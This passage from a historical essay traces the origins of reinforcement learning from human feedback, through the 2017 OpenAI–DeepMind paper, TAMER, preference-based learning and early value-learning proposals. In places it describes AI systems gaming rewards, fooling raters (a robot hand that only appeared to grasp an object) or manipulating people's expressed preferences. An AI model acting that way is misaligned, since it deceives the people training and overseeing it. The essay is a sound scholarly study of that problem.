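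The reviewers had no stake in the question and saw the same ancestry. NIPS (2017), the conference now called NeurIPS, published three reviews. One reviewer described the work as existing systems applied to much larger problems and called the extension trivial. Another found it "rather incremental" and not different enough from earlier preference-based work, naming a 2016 paper by Christian Wirth and co-authors. The third recommended acceptance and expected the paper to get a lot of attention. None of the three mentioned safety, alignment or human values in their reviews.

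The word "trivial" supports the view that the technique belonged to an existing field, which would probably have reached the same point eventually. But if the step was so easy, it is a little odd that nobody in that field had taken it. Researchers there may have lacked a reason to care about the result and an employer with plenty of computing power.

### The reference list

The preprint and the published version between them cite 45 works, which fall into eight groups by what they contribute.

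| Role in the paper | Works | Where they mostly came from |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback or preferences | 17 | Universities |
| Human preferences in design, animation and games | 4 | Universities |
| Inferring goals from behavior, imitation and related methods | 6 | Berkeley, Stanford, OpenAI, DeepMind |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 5 | DeepMind, Berkeley |
| Formulas for choice and ranking | 4 | Statistics, psychology, chess |
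| Software and test environments | 4 | Google, OpenAI, universities |
| Concerns about misaligned AI | 3 | FHI, Berkeley, industry |
| Technical work with ties to AI safety | 2 | FHI, Montreal, Berkeley |

Some works could go in more than one group. DeepMind's paper on Go, for instance, appears both as a success of reinforcement learning and as an example of learning from demonstrations. But moving a few of these would not change the overall proportions. Almost half of the list (21 works) is about learning from human feedback or preferences, five works have a clear connection to AI safety, and none is a MIRI publication.

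The two technical works in the last row had little to do with building the system. One is the workshop paper by Krueger and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues cite it, along with Akrour's 2012 paper, only for a better way of choosing questions, which is to estimate how useful each answer would be before asking for it. They left this to future work. The workshop paper does have ties to FHI, which Leike and Owain Evans both gave as their affiliation. A grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which funds AI-safety work, supported every author except Leike, and the acknowledgments include Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI.

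The other is a 2016 paper from Berkeley on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a robot tries to serve a person whose goals it doesn't know. In the preprint, Christiano and colleagues note that their method could count as a special case of the framework. They cut this comparison from the published version, along with the one to chess ratings, presumably to save space. Since they could remove it without changing anything else, the algorithm probably didn't come from that framework.

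### One sentence about motive

One sentence in the introduction cites the other three works connected to AI safety. Christiano and colleagues give the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write a good reward function for that, and a rough one may produce a robot that earns its reward without doing what people want. They write that this difficulty underlies recent concerns about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values, and they cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2016 article in *Scientific American* by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning by Dario Amodei, Christiano and four others. In the next sentence, they write that communicating our real goals to machines would be a significant step toward addressing those concerns.

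The introduction's citations for motive include Bostrom's book, which gave the value-loading problem its name, and they are about as direct as such citations get in a technical paper. But the introduction first gives another reason, which is that reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly where the reward was easy to specify, and overcoming this limit would make it much more useful. The abstract doesn't mention safety. Somebody who wanted only better robots could have written most of the same introduction and added the sentence on Bostrom for interest.

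The announcements make that reading hard to sustain. OpenAI's post opens with building safe AI systems, warns that getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behavior, and presents the project as typical of its safety team's work. Leike and colleagues describe it as the first result of a collaboration with OpenAI on technical AI safety. Companies like to look responsible, and the two posts use such similar wording about slightly wrong goals that they are hardly independent evidence. But they appeared within a day of each other in June 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT gave anyone a reason to dispute the credit. Both also assign the work to people whose job was safety, which is harder to dismiss as public relations.

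The warning about slightly wrong goals also closely resembles the early writers' argument that a capable machine will sacrifice whatever its goal leaves out. The paper's last sentence similarly looks forward to powerful systems "in the service of complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had long used "complexity of value" for the claim that no short formula captures what people care about. The sentence may be an unacknowledged reference to their work, although someone could easily arrive at those words without reading MIRI.

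There is a thin documented path to MIRI one step further back, through the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper mentions FHI's work on AI systems that learn human preferences and cites several MIRI publications. Amodei and his co-authors place both institutes in what they call the futurist community, and add that MIRI's work is more philosophical and has not focused much on modern machine learning. They were citing this work to explain how theirs differed from it.

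Christiano and colleagues cite Bostrom's book without specifying a chapter, and they don't use his term "value loading". The citations are therefore much better evidence that concern about AI safety in general motivated the paper than that the value-loading problem did.

### What the list leaves out

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" does not cite Christiano's own earlier posts about training machines on human approval. If his account to TIME of how he came to RLHF is accurate, the first author's earlier thinking was one of the main influences on the paper, yet it does not appear in the references. This fits the MacRobertses' argument that reference lists omit many of the influences on a paper.

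This kind of gap probably doesn't affect both accounts of RLHF equally. University researchers on human feedback published in conference proceedings, which other researchers routinely cite. Much of the early alignment field's thinking appeared in blog posts, forum discussions and technical reports, which many authors would hesitate to cite in a conference paper. A count of references will therefore tend to overstate the academic side's role. The bias has limits, though, because the same authors cited a magazine article by Russell and a book for general readers by Bostrom. If a MIRI report had supplied part of the algorithm, they could surely have cited it too.

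The workshop paper has connections to AI safety that its citations don't show. Two of its four authors worked at FHI, and AI safety funding paid for most of the team. The paper opens with the difficulty of translating human objectives into rewards, which is close to Bostrom's problem in ordinary engineering language. But Krueger and colleagues cite neither Bostrom nor MIRI, and a historian with only their reference list would place the paper entirely within academic machine learning.

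### Affiliations and acknowledgments

None of the 2017 paper's authors gave MIRI or FHI as an affiliation. Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI, and Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. Tom Brown is listed under Google Brain in the published version, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI. But affiliations show only where people worked at the time, so readers of the 2017 paper could not tell from them that Leike had listed FHI on the workshop paper.

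In the published version, Christiano and colleagues thank nine people from both research communities for reading drafts. Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot came from the academic side, although both had moved to DeepMind by then. They had co-written two of the cited works, including one on learning a reward from people's scores. Laurent Orseau, Pedro Ortega and Victoria Krakovna worked on safety at DeepMind, and Krakovna had also co-founded FLI. Evans was at FHI, and none of the nine worked at MIRI. Andrej Karpathy, Igor Mordatch and Jack Clark were colleagues from OpenAI, though none was known mainly for work on alignment.

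Comments on a draft come late, but they can easily lead to an added citation. Pietquin and Piot may have prompted the citation of their own paper, in which case the acknowledgment and the citation are one piece of evidence, not two.

The authors also thank four contractors by name, "and other contractors", for providing the choices used to train the agents. They thank OpenAI and DeepMind for supporting the research and encouraging the collaboration, but no outside funder. Because both companies paid for the work themselves, part of the question about motive is why each already had a safety team in 2017 and why those teams hired the people they did.

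## Researchers who trained agents from human feedback outside the alignment field

The 2017 paper took most of its method from university researchers, who had by then spent about a decade training programs on human judgment. Nothing in their papers suggests that they got the idea from MIRI or FHI, so the academic account of RLHF appears to be separate from the alignment account. For practical reasons, they wanted robots and programs that an ordinary person could teach.

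### TAMER and the trainer's approval

Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, described a Tetris player that people trained by signaling approval or disapproval of its moves. For every place where the falling piece could land, the program predicted how much the trainer would approve, and it chose the place with the highest prediction. When the trainer gave a signal, the program compared it with the prediction and corrected itself. If f lists how a move changes 22 features of the board (the heights of the columns, for example), w holds a weight for each feature, and h is the trainer's signal, then the correction is

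w ← w + α(h − w·f)f

where α is a small constant that sets how far the weights move. If the trainer gave no signal, the program changed nothing, since the trainer might simply have been satisfied.

Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, trained TAMER to play Tetris. By the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, while the fastest earlier learner in Knox and Stone's comparison needed 120 games to reach 50. But TAMER stopped improving almost immediately, whereas a genetic algorithm that learned nothing in its first 500 games eventually cleared 586,103 lines per game.

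TAMER had a learned model of human approval nine years before the 2017 paper, but it lacked reinforcement learning. Knox and Stone wrote that nobody should see it as a reinforcement learning algorithm, because it chose moves only for immediate approval and never added up future reward. They assumed that a trainer already considers a move's long-term effects. This assumption greatly reduces the computing needed, but it limits the program to moves whose merit the trainer can see at the time.

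A year later, Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) extended the method to a task too fast for people to judge each action. A simulated car had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it acted about every 150 milliseconds. The program therefore spread the feedback from each key press over the car's actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. On average, cars trained by people collected more total reward in 20 attempts than cars that learned alone, although the worst trainers' cars did somewhat worse than one of the automatic learners.

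Knox and Stone knew that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, so the same move earns a lower rating later. Asking trainers to compare two performances avoids part of this problem, because a trainer who has become stricter may still prefer the same one.

Both papers contain the argument, later important to alignment researchers, that people can judge things they can't do. Flying a simulated helicopter takes an expert, but Knox and Stone thought that anybody able to judge the flight could train an agent to fly it. They also wrote, "Behavior is correct if and only if the human trainer deems it correct." They saw this as an advantage because it let the trainer change the goal at will, but it is also very close to the reward button that Yudkowsky had warned about.

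### Two papers in Athens

Preference-based reinforcement learning began with two papers at the same European machine-learning conference, which, according to the proceedings, was held in Athens from September 5 to 9, 2011. The two papers are a convenient, small test of parallel discovery.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag developed the method in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) with swarms of small robots in mind. Nobody can demonstrate what one robot in a swarm should do, and often nobody knows, because the goal is a behavior of the whole swarm. An expert can still watch two attempts and say which was better. The robot performed a behavior, the expert ranked it against earlier ones, and the software learned a scoring function from the rankings. The robot then used that function to search for a better behavior to show the expert.

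The scoring function is closer to a modern reward model than it looks. The software grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, recorded what share of its time the robot spent in each cluster, and gave each cluster a weight. If w(x_t) is the weight of the cluster that the robot is in at step t, the score for a run of H steps is in effect

J = [w(x₁) + w(x₂) + … + w(x_H)] / H

For clips of equal length, this differs from the clip totals in the 2017 paper only by a constant factor. The learning rule differs more. Akrour and colleagues required the preferred run to score at least one point higher than the other, with a penalty for falling short, rather than using the Bradley–Terry formula. The 2017 paper describes the features in Akrour's work as hand-coded, which is unfair to this method because the robot built the clusters from its own readings, without a programmer telling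 it what mattered.

Akrour and colleagues used no human feedback in their experiments. The expert that judged the robot's attempts was a formula that preferred whichever run got closer to the target or reached it sooner. The robots were also simulated, although the paper was about doing without simulators. The stated reason was reproducibility, which is fair. In a maze, the robot reached its target after showing the expert 39 attempts on average, against 140 for a search that used the expert's rankings directly.

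In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues began by observing that numerical rewards are often missing or arbitrary. Their example is a simulation of cancer treatment, whose designers had set the reward for a patient's death at −60. The designers needed eight such scores and four thresholds, and had noticed that the results depended heavily on them.

Cheng's group replaced the numbers with comparisons between actions. In a given situation, the software tried each possible action in a simulator, continued with its current strategy, and compared the outcomes. A separate small model for each pair of actions learned which one tended to win, and the software ranked the actions by combining the models' votes. Ranking 17 actions this way takes 136 models. In the cancer problem, one treatment beat another if the patient survived only under the first. If the patient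 survived under both, a treatment won only if it did at least as well on both tumor size and toxicity, so many pairs of treatments could not be ranked. The software learned from 1,000 simulated patients, and again no human made any of the comparisons.

The two papers look independent. Neither cites the other, and their reference lists, of 29 and 17 works, have no entries in common. The groups worked in different countries, with different funders and different applications. Both papers went to the same conference, so neither group could easily have read the other's in time to borrow from it. It is still possible that the groups had some contact that left no record.

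It is less clear whether Akrour's and Cheng's groups made the same discovery. Both used comparisons in place of numerical rewards, and if that is the discovery, they made it at the same time. But only Akrour's group learned a score from an expert's judgment of whole performances and then searched for behavior that would raise it. Cheng's method does not model a person's judgment, and in the first set of experiments the comparisons came from a numerical reward that the simulator supplied. If the discovery is defined narrowly enough to be useful for the history of RLHF, it seems more accurate to say that Akrour's group made it and Cheng's group did closely related work.

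The groups' work also had a common cause. By 2011 researchers had well-developed software for learning rankings, partly from work on search engines, and each group brought some of it into reinforcement learning. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) had connected the two subjects in April, though it inferred preferences from observed behavior. This fits Merton's account of multiple discoveries, and the discovery would probably have happened without MIRI.

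The two groups soon came into contact. Two months after the conference, Cheng's group submitted a longer version of their paper, *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012), in which they call Akrour's framework quite similar to their own. Akrour's group reused the cancer problem, but their simulated expert added tumor size to toxicity, the kind of trade-off Cheng's group had been trying to avoid. Akrour later spent more than six years at the technical university in Darmstadt, where Fürnkranz worked, and in 2017 the two co-wrote a survey of the field with Christian Wirth and Gerhard Neumann. Anyone who started from that survey would probably think the field was a single school of research.

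### Fewer questions, shorter clips

People are slow and get bored, so researchers next tried to ask them fewer questions. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) chose each new performance to show the expert by estimating how much the expert's answer would help. On both the cancer problem and the valley car, after about 15 comparisons by the expert, the method matched a rival that had started from an expert's demonstration. The neural networks that chose the actions had 397 parameters for the cancer problem and 37 for the car.

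Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, shortened the performances shown to the expert to pairs of clips, mostly ten steps long. They argued that people find short clips easier to assess. In a 2011 paper, Akrour's group had remarked that an expert might like or dislike only a fragment of a performance, but had left the idea for later. Wilson's group discuss that paper but don't say whether they took the idea from it or thought of it themselves.

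The 2017 paper collected feedback much as Wilson's group did, but Wilson's program learned something different from it. It assumed that the expert has a target way of behaving in mind and prefers whichever clip is closer to it. If d₁ and d₂ are the expected distances of the two clips from that target behavior, the chance that the expert prefers clip 1 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = Φ((d₂ − d₁)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how noisy the expert's answers are. The program used the answers to infer the target behavior directly, with no reward in between. That limits it in an important way: a program that tries to match what the expert has in mind has no reason to find something better. The 2017 researchers combined Wilson's clips with a learned reward, as in Akrour's work, and so left the agent free to surprise the people training it.

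*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) presented the approach as a new way to program. The computer proposes two solutions, the user picks one, and the software estimates both what the user wants and how reliable the user's judgment is. The researchers reported that a handful of interactions could be enough. Their conference poster lists their work alongside Knox's and Wilson's as examples of interactive learning in robotics. None of the three preference papers from 2011 and 2012 by Akrour's and Cheng's groups had cited TAMER, so RLHF's academic ancestry included at least two traditions whose researchers took some years to notice each other's work.

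### Neural networks arrive

In 2017 James MacGlashan and co-authors published COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which addressed the trainers' shifting standards. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) describes its central idea, which is to treat feedback as a judgment of the agent's current behavior. Praise means that an action was better than what the agent usually does, so it should fade once the action becomes a habit. COACH shifts the agent's behavior toward praised actions and away from criticized ones without needing a fixed model of what the trainer likes. However, old feedback loses its meaning as the agent changes, so there is no reward model to keep and reuse once the trainer is gone.

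*Deep TAMER* (September 2017), which Stone co-wrote, added a deep neural network to Knox and Stone's method so that it could learn from the images on an Atari screen. In the experiment, nine people each trained an agent to play Bowling, and after 15 minutes every agent matched or beat its trainer's average score. The trainers had played only two games each, so their averages were easy to match, but 15 minutes of one person's time is very little. As with the earlier method, somebody has to watch the agent live, and the agent still pursues immediate approval.

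Deep TAMER appeared three months after the paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, so its date doesn't prove that it was independent. But three months is a short time to conceive a project, recruit people and write it up, and the TAMER researchers were probably already moving toward neural networks. Knox and Stone had named multi-layer networks as a suitable model of the trainer in 2009.

### Dialogue, translation and summaries

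Researchers in language processing had a different reason for using human feedback. They usually trained systems to imitate reference texts and scored the output by how much it overlapped with them. But reference texts are expensive, and a good sentence can share few words with the reference.

In 2012 Hiroaki Sugiyama and two co-authors in Japan learned a reward function for a dialogue system because, they said, designers find such functions hard to set by hand. They had people rate whole dialogues, turned the ratings into pairwise preferences, and looked for a reward function that agreed with those preferences. The work is an early example of learning a reward for language from people's judgments, and the 2017 paper lists it among its predecessors.

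Translation was a more natural use, since many people who can't translate a sentence can still rate a translation. From 2016, Artem Sokolov, Julia Kreutzer, Stefan Riezler and others studied systems that receive a score for the one translation they produce, without access to the correct one. In these early experiments, a program calculated the scores from reference translations. In 2017, Khanh Nguyen, Hal Daumé III and Jordan Boyd-Graber made the simulated scores coarser and less consistent, to resemble those of real raters. They called translation a natural candidate for "reinforcement learning from human feedback", years before the phrase became the name of a technique.

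In 2018, Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Riezler collected real people's judgments on 800 translations, trained a model to predict them, and used its predictions as the reward for a translation system. Quality rose by more than one point on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations. This was the whole RLHF procedure applied to a language task, at a tiny scale. They also found that five-point ratings were easier to learn from than comparisons, which counts against the view that comparisons were the essential discovery. In a related test at eBay the same year, customers' star ratings of translations were too unreliable to help, but the researchers did get improvements from the way customers searched.

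Florian Böhm and co-authors applied the same procedure to summaries in 2019. Systems trained to score well on the usual overlap measure often wrote summaries that people disliked, so Böhm's group learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 summaries. People preferred the resulting summaries. The paper came out in September, the same month as OpenAI's first experiments with human preferences and language models.

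The work from 2018 and 2019 is weaker evidence of independence than the work from 2012 and 2016, because by 2018 anyone in machine learning could have read the 2017 paper. It is better evidence about motive, because people in this field had a reason to want learned rewards that was unrelated to very capable machines. Their existing measure of quality was bad.

### Whom they cited and who paid

Five of the earlier papers, by three groups, contain 114 references in total, counting repeats. None is to Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MIRI (under either of its names) or FHI.

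| Paper | References | Stated reason for the work | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone, 2008 | 18 | Faster learning; trainers without technical skills | US National Science Foundation; DARPA, the US military's research agency |
| Knox and Stone, 2009 | 18 | Fewer costly mistakes during learning; lay trainers | The same two agencies |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | 29 | Swarm robots that nobody can simulate well or demonstrate for | European Union; French national research agency |
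| Cheng and colleagues, 2011 | 17 | Numerical rewards that are missing or arbitrary | German Science Foundation |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | 32 | Fewer comparisons for the expert to make | European Union; French national research agency |

*Superintelligence* came out too late for any of the five papers to cite, but MIRI and FHI had existed for years. A missing citation might be an ordinary omission, but all five papers give full reasons for the work, and those reasons don't involve either institute's ideas. The acknowledgments don't support the alignment account either. The only person they name is Ian Fasel, who had written with Knox and Stone on the same subject.

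Some of these researchers' reasons sound like safety concerns. Knox and Stone didn't want a self-driving car to learn by crashing into barriers and endangering pedestrians. But they were worried about accidents while the machine is still incompetent, whereas the value-loading problem gets worse as the machine becomes more capable. Cheng's group came closer to the value-loading problem when they objected to forcing human values into arbitrary numbers, such as −60 for a dead patient, though they seem to have reached that objection through medicine.

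The closest thing to a shared ancestor is inverse reinforcement learning. Four of the five papers cite a 2004 paper on it by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, and Akrour's two also cite the 2000 paper by Ng and Stuart Russell, who later became a prominent voice on AI risk. But they cite this work mainly to point out a limitation, that it requires someone who can demonstrate the task. Akrour's co-author Michèle Sebag traced the idea of teaching machines by reward to Alan Turing, opening *Machine learning and the expert in the loop* (2014) with his 1950 paper on computing machinery and intelligence.

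### Would it have led to RLHF unaided?

There is a good case that RLHF would have been developed without the alignment field. Researchers with no visible tie to that field built a learned model of human approval in 2008, used comparisons of performances in 2011, used short clips in 2012 and allowed for unreliable users in 2014. Others were using human judgments to train dialogue and translation systems. The first TAMER paper had already argued that judging is easier than doing. Steady public funding supported all this work, and researchers had several independent reasons to pursue it, so the loss of any one person or grant would probably not have stopped it. The remaining step, which one reviewer of the 2017 paper called trivial, was to add a large neural network and a modern learning algorithm.

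Outside the alignment field, work on training agents from human feedback stayed very small for nine years. TAMER had nine trainers for Tetris and 19 for Mountain Car. The preference papers of 2011 and 2012 mostly used formulas instead of people to make the comparisons, and controllers with at most a few hundred parameters. None of these groups seems to have tried to gather thousands of comparisons, partly because they thought a good method should need very few.

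In a 2024 talk, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour treats preference-based reinforcement learning and RLHF as two names for one thing, and calls the 2017 paper one of the first versions with deep networks. He doesn't complain about credit, but he lists what he sees as the paper's concessions to scale: it drew its questions from whatever the agent happened to have done, measured uncertainty crudely, and chose questions by a simple rule. He thinks it is unrealistic to expect the 500 or more answers that such methods need, and objects that spreading the work over several raters defeats the purpose of fitting a machine to one person. His current project applies the approach to crop management, where different farmers want different things.

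Those concessions matter very little to a company training a chatbot for the public, because it can pay for many thousands of answers and wants a product that suits people in general. So the academic researchers had most of the technique but were improving it in a direction that led away from ChatGPT. Someone had to decide that it was worth collecting hundreds or thousands of comparisons, and the people who made that decision in 2017 worked on safety teams.

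In the same talk, Akrour groups his own 2014 work with the 2017 paper, because both learn a reward from preferences and then train on it. He groups the 2012 paper by Fürnkranz's team with direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that trains language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. On that view, each of the two papers from Athens anticipated a different modern technique, which complicates any simple line of descent. But this is a judgment about resemblance, made by one of the people involved after RLHF had become famous.

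The small scale of the experiments before 2017 is also weaker evidence than it first appears. The learning algorithms in the 2017 paper dated from 2015 and 2016, so university researchers had had only a year or two to try the same combination. Before that, even a group with a thousand willing raters would have had no good way to use their answers to train an agent to play Atari games from the screen. The experiments may have stayed small for nine years because researchers lacked better tools, and Deep TAMER suggests that some of them adopted those tools as soon as they could.

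## The value-learning papers of 2001 to 2015 and who cited them

If RLHF grew out of the value-loading problem, its developers probably learned something from the papers that tried to solve that problem. There were very few. As late as February 2015, the organizer of an online group reading Bostrom's book wrote in *Superintelligence 21* that a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey was "the main thing written on it in the field of AI safety." The proposal most like RLHF dates from 2001, and its author worked at neither MIRI nor FHI.

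### Hibbard and the smiley faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), published in his visualization column for a computer graphics magazine, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin asked how people could live safely with machines far more intelligent than themselves. He thought laws like Isaac Asimov's would fail, because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine might look for loopholes. Instead, he proposed training simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned recognition into a more complex machine, which would get positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they weren't.

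That is the outline of RLHF, seven years before TAMER. Software learns to recognize a human reaction, and its output becomes the reward for training something else. But the outline is only about a paragraph long, with no algorithm or experiment. Hibbard's machine would watch how people felt in general, whereas an RLHF rater judges a particular answer. He also warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because it might then learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people.

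Hibbard's 2004 revision is even closer to RLHF. He had decided that a recognizer trained only once would be unsafe in a changing world, so he proposed two learning processes that run together. One keeps learning to recognize people and their happiness, reinforced by people's agreement. The other learns how to behave, using rewards from the first. The 2017 system from OpenAI and DeepMind had much the same arrangement, since its reward model kept learning from new human choices while the agent trained.

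Yudkowsky had Hibbard in mind when he described a machine that fills the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) objected on a mailing list that this example assumed a poor implementation. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, its recognizer will be more accurate than people, who can tell a molecular smiley from a happy human.

Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that labeled examples alone can't determine which concept a machine learns. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept like "smile" classifies each image as yes or no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. However many photographs people label, an enormous number of concepts will fit all the labels, and some of those count the molecular smiley as a smile. Which one the machine learns depends on how it generalizes. People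 reject the smiley because they know what they want from the machine, but ordinary photographs don't contain that information.

Yudkowsky also argued that the plan would fail even with a perfect recognizer. It would seem to work while the machine was weak and could get smiles only by pleasing people, but a strong machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. He concluded that designers would have to go beyond learning from human-labeled data.

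RLHF is learning from human-labeled data, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, warned against the closest approach to it in the early literature. A warning can also influence a design, and "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) does describe collecting new judgments as the agent changed, which helps with situations that the early labels missed. But the paper's evidence for doing so was its Pong experiment, and it doesn't cite Yudkowsky.

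In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard admitted that his machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, and he credited Dewey and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter with describing the general problem. He still denied the claim about smiling faces. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015) that Hibbard's machine would mass-produce cheap animatronic figures that look happy, and cited the 2012 note as Hibbard's acknowledgment of "this flaw", but Hibbard had conceded a different one.

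### Dewey's rule and RLHF's

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition. A machine built on it would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it would act where those wishes agree. RLHF instead uses a rater's current opinion, formed after a short look at two answers. Nobody knew how to compute an extrapolated volition, so an engineer could hardly have copied the proposal.

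Dewey's "Learning What to Value" (2011) was nearer to a design. LessWrong's *Value Learning*, an encyclopedia entry, credits him with suggesting value learning. Dewey began by arguing against reinforcement learning, because a machine trained that way pursues reward, whatever people meant the reward to stand for. He replaced the reward with a collection of utility functions, each of which gives a number to every possible course of events, and had the machine estimate how likely each function is to be the right one. In simplified notation, the machine chooses its action by this rule:

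best action = argmax over a of Σ_h P(h | past, a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h)

Here h is a complete history of what the machine does and observes, including the future, and U is one candidate utility function. P(h | past, a) is the chance of that history if the machine takes action a. P(U | h) is the chance that U is the right function, given all the evidence in h.

RLHF begins by fitting one reward function, r̂, to people's choices. Training then looks for the policy π, or way of behaving, that earns the most of it:

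best policy = argmax over π of Σ_h P(h | π) r̂(h)

Versions for language models also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which doesn't matter for the comparison.

Both rules weight histories by their probability and score them with a goal inferred from evidence. If Dewey's machine assigned probability 1 to one utility function and could never revise it, the inner sum would reduce to U(h), and the machine would do nearly what RLHF does. In that sense, RLHF is value learning without the uncertainty, which was most of what Dewey had added.

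*Value learners & wireheading*, an explanation of Dewey's rule, uses the example of a drone that delivers a sandwich to either the customer's workplace or her home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone assigns a 60% chance to her wanting it at work and 40% to her wanting it at home, and that the right place is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. Flying to work has an expected value of 6 and flying home 4. If the drone can phone her first, and the delay subtracts 1, then phoning is worth 9, because every future in which she answers also contains the evidence of where she wants the sandwich. A drone with a single fitted reward of 6 for work and 4 for home flies to her workplace. It would phone only if people had already rewarded it for phoning.

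Using a single reward function loses nothing if no more evidence can arrive. P(U | h) is then the same for every future, so the inner sum becomes an average of the candidate functions, which is itself a single function. RLHF usually lacks an agent that takes into account what it may later learn about its goal when it chooses actions. The disagreement among the 2017 system's reward models was a trace of this, but the software used it only to pick questions.

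The two rules also treat praise differently. *Superintelligence 21* gives the example of an owner who calls certain actions "friendly." A reinforcement learner would try to get the owner to say the word as often as possible. A value learner would treat the word as evidence about a separate goal, and would gain nothing by tricking the owner into saying it, because the trick would make the evidence less reliable. One commenter objected that the two are equivalent, because if the owner's word creates the training examples, a machine that forces the owner to say it has found a valid pattern in the data. The reply was that this depends on whether the machine treats the word as a cause or a consequence of an action being good.

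RLHF has no built-in protection against outputs that fool the rater. Its reward model predicts which output a rater will pick, but does not separately estimate what she would pick if nothing had fooled her. This is why the robot hand that only seemed to be holding an object scored well.

Dewey's rule can also give an agent a reason to influence the evidence about people's values, because it scores each future by the values that the evidence in that future supports. If customers who want home delivery value it more than customers who want office delivery value that, the drone has a reason to talk the customer into saying "home." Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), an FHI paper that cites Dewey, works out when some kinds of agent have this incentive and describes an "indifferent" agent that would not have it.

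Dewey's rule is also impossible to compute, because it sums over every possible future and every candidate utility function, whereas RLHF needs only samples of what the system actually does. RLHF shares the rule's general idea of inferring a goal, which Hibbard and others had proposed a decade earlier, but lacks most of what Dewey added. The *method* of RLHF is therefore very unlikely to have come from his paper.

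### Bostrom's list and Soares's training data

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed ways to give a machine values. *Superintelligence 20*, from the same reading group, summarizes the first few as writing the values out by hand, selecting for them by artificial evolution, and using reinforcement learning. Bostrom thought reinforcement learning was dangerous, and he treated value learning as a separate option. RLHF doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it learns a goal from evidence and then uses reinforcement learning to pursue it.

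Bostrom's version of value learning is close to Dewey's. The machine has probabilities for what the world is like and, for each possible world, probabilities for which values are correct. The hard part is to define "correct" without already knowing the answer, and Bostrom discussed three suggestions. Yudkowsky suggested pointing the machine at whatever people are talking about when they use certain words. Bostrom himself suggested having the machine adopt the values of AI systems elsewhere in the universe, an idea he called a Hail Mary. Christiano suggested defining the values as what a simulated person would report after having vast computing power to think with. None of these would have led a programmer to the idea of paying people to compare video clips, but Christiano later became first author of the 2017 paper.

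Soares came closer to machine learning. He pointed out that nobody can write down a rule for recognizing cats in video, but people can train a program to do it, and the same indirect approach might work for values. The program would learn from labeled examples to rate outcomes, and a planner would then aim for the ones with high ratings. The program is effectively a reward model, except that it rates states of the world, while reward models in RLHF usually rate text.

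Most of Soares's report is about what could go wrong. For example, programmers might train a system to make diamond, using examples that they label by counting carbon atoms. If the system later adopts a theory of physics with protons and electrons in place of atoms, its model of the world may no longer contain anything it recognizes as carbon, and the labels will stop meaning anything. Training data also leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. Soares wanted the system to notice such gaps and ask about them, but he could imagine one that spends a week asking about wind patterns and asks whether people need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest.

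In a footnote, he dismissed the simpler approach of having a user give rewards, for the same reason Yudkowsky objected to the reward button. He also doubted that human approval could serve as a final test. A powerful search for convincing moral arguments could find some that are invalid but irresistible, and people couldn't reliably label them as invalid because hearing the arguments would persuade them.

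The 2015 version of the report, since replaced, cites 20 works, none of them about TAMER or preference-based reinforcement learning. MIRI's researcher on learning from labeled data thus overlooked the academics who were doing it, just as they had overlooked MIRI. The report doesn't cite Dewey either, although Soares was working in the same small field, on the question in Dewey's title, and surely knew of the paper. A missing citation therefore can't by itself rule out influence on OpenAI.

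### Inverse reinforcement learning as a bridge

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behavior, is the most plausible meeting point for the two literatures, because both cite it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the rewards under which an observed behavior would be optimal. There are always too many to identify a single reward from behavior alone. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits anything a person might do, because it makes all behavior equally good.

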